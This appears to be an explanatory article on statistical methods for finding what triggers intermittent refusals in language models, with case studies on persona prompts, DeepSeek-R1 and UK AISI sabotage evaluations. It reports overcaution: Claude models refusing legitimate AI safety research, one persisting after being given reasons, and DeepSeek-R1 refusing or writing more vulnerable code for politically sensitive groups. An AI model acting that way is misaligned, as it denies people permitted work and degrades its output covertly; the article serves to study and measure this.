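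Choosing the mixed prompts introduces a new selection effect. A prompt with a 95% refusal probability has a 19% chance of looking mixed in four runs. When it does, the model has answered at least once, so the observed compliance rate is at least 25% even though the true rate is 5%. Jordan therefore measured the baseline again in a third set of runs.

A one-pass screen also misses prompts. A prompt with a 30% refusal probability has a 70% chance of being answered on its single run, in which case it never reaches the second stage. A tester looking for intermittent refusals should also resend a random sample of the answered prompts.

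### Finding candidates

Models seem to be poor at predicting their own refusals, so asking a model why it refused may not reveal the trigger. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write 40 questions that it would find hard to answer, it refused only 9 of them at least once in four runs. GPT-5.6 sol then saw lists of questions that Opus 5 had refused and answered, and wrote 40 new ones. Opus 5 refused 28 of these at least once. With the same approach, the yield was only 23% when each question had to combine an assigned type of institution with an assigned criticism.

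Comparing refused prompts with similar answered ones is a good way to collect candidate triggers. A model's stated reasons for refusing can add to the list, but they need the same testing as any other guess.

### Varying many features at once

A tester with a list of candidate triggers could test each one in a separate experiment. Detecting a rise in the refusal probability from 10% to 20% takes about 200 runs per condition, so testing eight candidates against a shared baseline would take about 1,800 runs.

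A factorial design needs far fewer runs because every run helps test all eight features. For each run, the tester tosses a coin for every feature and includes those that come up heads. In 400 runs, each feature is present about 200 times and absent about 200 times, and the other seven are balanced on average between the two groups.

Each feature's measured effect is averaged over the presence and absence of the others, so triggers that work only in combination appear weaker than they are. If two features together raise the refusal probability by 40 points and neither has any effect alone, each will have an average effect of 20 points. If the same rise requires three features together, each will have an average effect of only 10 points. After finding features with some effect, the tester should look at pairs of them.

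Removing one feature at a time works well when the tester already has a condition with a high refusal rate. The tester removes the user description, runs the prompt repeatedly, restores the description, then does the same with the file and each remaining feature. This finds any feature that the refusals depend on. It fails if two features can each cause refusals alone, because removing one leaves the other in place. Adding features one at a time to a clean prompt will find both.

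For a long system prompt, it is faster to remove half of the text, see whether the refusal rate falls, and continue with the half that contains the trigger. Six rounds are enough to find one sentence among 64. However, if each round has a 5% chance of selecting the wrong half because of sampling noise, the search will end at the wrong sentence about a quarter of the time.

Jordan used a targeted version of this approach on requests that models had sometimes refused. Most of them asked for something usable, such as a procedure, a script or a template. For 265 of these, Jordan had a rewrite that asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. Each rewrite got four fresh runs, and 263 never drew an agreed refusal.

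Some would have passed by luck, because the original prompts were refused only intermittently. Jordan estimated how many by giving each original prompt a range of plausible refusal probabilities based on its own record. For example, with a uniform prior, a prompt refused in two of four runs has a 12% chance of passing four new runs. These chances add up to about 29 prompts, with a 95% range of 20 to 39, so luck can't explain the 263 that passed. A control for rewording itself is still missing, and Jordan notes that nobody has yet run paraphrases that still ask for the same usable content.

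### Avoiding false discoveries

Each extra candidate adds another chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks 120 features that have no effect and reports those with p below 0.05, they will report about six.

Looking only at the most extreme result has the same problem. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote one of their choice tasks in 37 ways. A tester might do the same with a refusal prompt and run each wording 20 times. Even if every wording had the same 10% probability of refusal, some would almost certainly get no refusals, and about four times in five, at least one other would be refused in 25% or more of its runs.

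Holm's method limits the chance of reporting even one false trigger. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of candidates, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its cutoff and reports the candidates before it. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false triggers among those reported, for example to 5%. With ten candidates, the tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the next with 0.010, the next with 0.015, and so on, then finds the last p-value that is at or below its cutoff and reports that candidate and all those before it.

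| Candidate | p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.003 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.014 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| F | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

(The other four candidates have p-values above 0.1.)

Without a correction, the tester would report six triggers. Holm's method keeps A and B, and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps A to E. The longer list makes sense if the tester will check each candidate again, since a false one then only adds some runs. Holm's method is safer for a published claim about a particular trigger.

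Both methods work only if the tester counts every candidate trigger they tried, including those that showed no effect. Neither method corrects the estimated effect sizes, which are usually too large for the candidates that pass because they passed partly by luck.

Fresh runs solve this problem for the prompts already in the test, and new prompts show whether the trigger works beyond them. Kaplan used new prompts in the study of changes in model behavior. After a preliminary run on seven traits, Kaplan wrote new questions for the two that showed the clearest changes and reported results only from those questions.

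### Do descriptions of people trigger refusals?

The largest search of this kind in the literature on harmless requests is *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability on 16 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt asked whether "a Muslim person" would classify a text as offensive, so the persona did not describe the user. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. Each task had nine wordings, of which six told the model to reply only with a label and three left the form of the answer open.

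Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had fifteen personas and nine wordings, which made 135 possible combinations for each text. They drew ten at random per text, giving about 127,000 prompts per model. They ran each prompt once with greedy decoding, so they could measure the share of prompts refused but not whether any particular refusal was intermittent.

On average, the models refused 1.4% of the sentence-logic prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts. Rates varied widely between models. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the offensiveness prompts, while Qwen2.5-32B refused none. In a sensitivity analysis, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated persona effects, which might be due to other factors.

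For some models, the results look different in their comparison with prompts that mention no persona. These are the largest increases they report on the offensiveness task.

| Model | Refusals with a persona | Refusals without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.3% | 0.0% | 17.3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0.0% | 13.2 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% | 12.4 points |
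| Gemma 2 27B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.8 points |

For Qwen1.5-32B and the two Gemma models, nearly all refusals occurred only when the prompt mentioned a persona. Knowing that the choice of model matters more than the persona across all 16 models doesn't help an operator who runs one of these three. The ranking of the two factors also depends on which models the study included. It included Llama 2, which refused most of the offensiveness prompts, and models that refused almost none, which makes the choice of model look very important.

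Refusal rates also varied between personas. Averaged over the models and the two sensitive tasks, the rate was 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and 4.3% for a man. Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender personas, while several Llama models refused most often for Black and white personas. The study's regression gives each persona a single effect shared by all models, so it can't represent these differences between models.

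Wording mattered more for some models than its last place in the ranking suggests. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts with an open answer format. Since these were a third of the prompts and its overall refusal rate was 17.3%, it must have refused almost none of the others. The persona and the open format seem to have caused refusals only in combination. Llama 2 13B, by contrast, refused 74% of the open-format prompts, which was below its overall average.

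The refusal labels are a weak point because the text rule counts any response that begins with "No," as a refusal, and "No, a Muslim person would not..." is an ordinary answer to several of the open persona prompts. Asking the model for the label alone would make such answers rarer, just as it would real refusals. Nobody checked the refusal labels by hand, and reading a hundred of the supposed refusals from Qwen1.5-32B would largely settle whether they are real.

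If the labels are mostly right, the study's conclusion is fair for the average model and for the newest Llama and Qwen models it tested, which hardly refused. It is wrong for several other models, where a persona added more than 12 points. The newer Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models did, so the effect did not shrink with every generation.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive groups

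CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a search for triggers in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 versions of the system prompt, which varied whom the code was for or where they were based. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 runs. CrowdStrike ran the open model directly, so a provider's filter can't have caused the refusals.

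When the system prompt described the code as being for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the time. Western models almost always wrote the code. In some of the refused runs, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described the group as sensitive but still included a decision to help and a detailed plan, and the final response was a one-line refusal. Reading the reasoning therefore helped to identify the trigger, but not to predict whether the model would refuse.

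DeepSeek-R1's 45% refusal rate on ordinary programming tasks that mention Falun Gong is too high to be chance in 121 comparisons, provided that the model rarely refuses the same tasks without the mention. CrowdStrike doesn't publish that baseline, and the Western models' results show only that the tasks were harmless. The test also included code for the Islamic State, and a refusal rate for that version would help show whether the model reacts to Chinese political concerns or to controversial groups in general.

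The average also doesn't show whether the refusals were random. If every task had a 45% refusal probability, only about 5% of tasks would have no refusals in five runs. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, 55% would have none and the other 45% would have five. CrowdStrike has the counts that would distinguish these cases but reports only the total.

The evidence for CrowdStrike's main finding, about insecure code, is weaker. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without trigger words and 27.2% of the time for an industrial control system based in Tibet. If the 250 runs on each side are treated as independent, this difference has a p-value of about 0.03. Holm's method would require about 0.0004 for the strongest of 120 comparisons. Comparing results task by task might be more precise, but CrowdStrike mentions no correction for the number of versions it tried. Lawfare called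 the result genuinely concerning but suspected that CrowdStrike might have cherry-picked its worst examples. Repeating the Tibet comparison on new tasks would test that suspicion.

### Claude models and safety research

The UK AI Security Institute gave models simulated research jobs inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help.

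Each scenario combined four features, so that one could vary while the others stayed fixed: the goal of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Making a different model the subject of the research did not change the overall refusal rate. The rate fell considerably when ordinary goals, such as improving a model's mathematics, replaced safety-related ones, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. The goal of the research is therefore the best candidate for the trigger.

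The comparison was imperfect because the user was played by another language model, which was instructed to find misbehavior and sometimes turned a harmless task into a questionable one. For instance, it changed a request to improve mathematics into a request to train models to solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. Souly and colleagues noticed this and repeated the ordinary tasks without that instruction. Refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the pre-release Opus 4.5.

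The simulated user could also rewind a conversation after a refusal and try a different approach. If a model refuses 30% of the time and the user makes up to three attempts, 30% of scenarios will contain a refusal but fewer than 3% will end in one. Souly and colleagues dealt with this by reporting separate results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts.

They also describe two refusals from their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help adjust transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. It complied after a researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, while the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. These refusals show that the behavior also occurs outside simulations, but we can't tell whether the file changed Sonnet's answer, because a second attempt without it might also have succeeded.

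In a later round of tests, the result was very different. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 across 297 scenarios. The institute had expanded and improved the scenarios since the earlier tests, and the models now worked without a user throughout. The change in models probably explains much of the drop, but only running the old and new models on the same scenarios would show how much.
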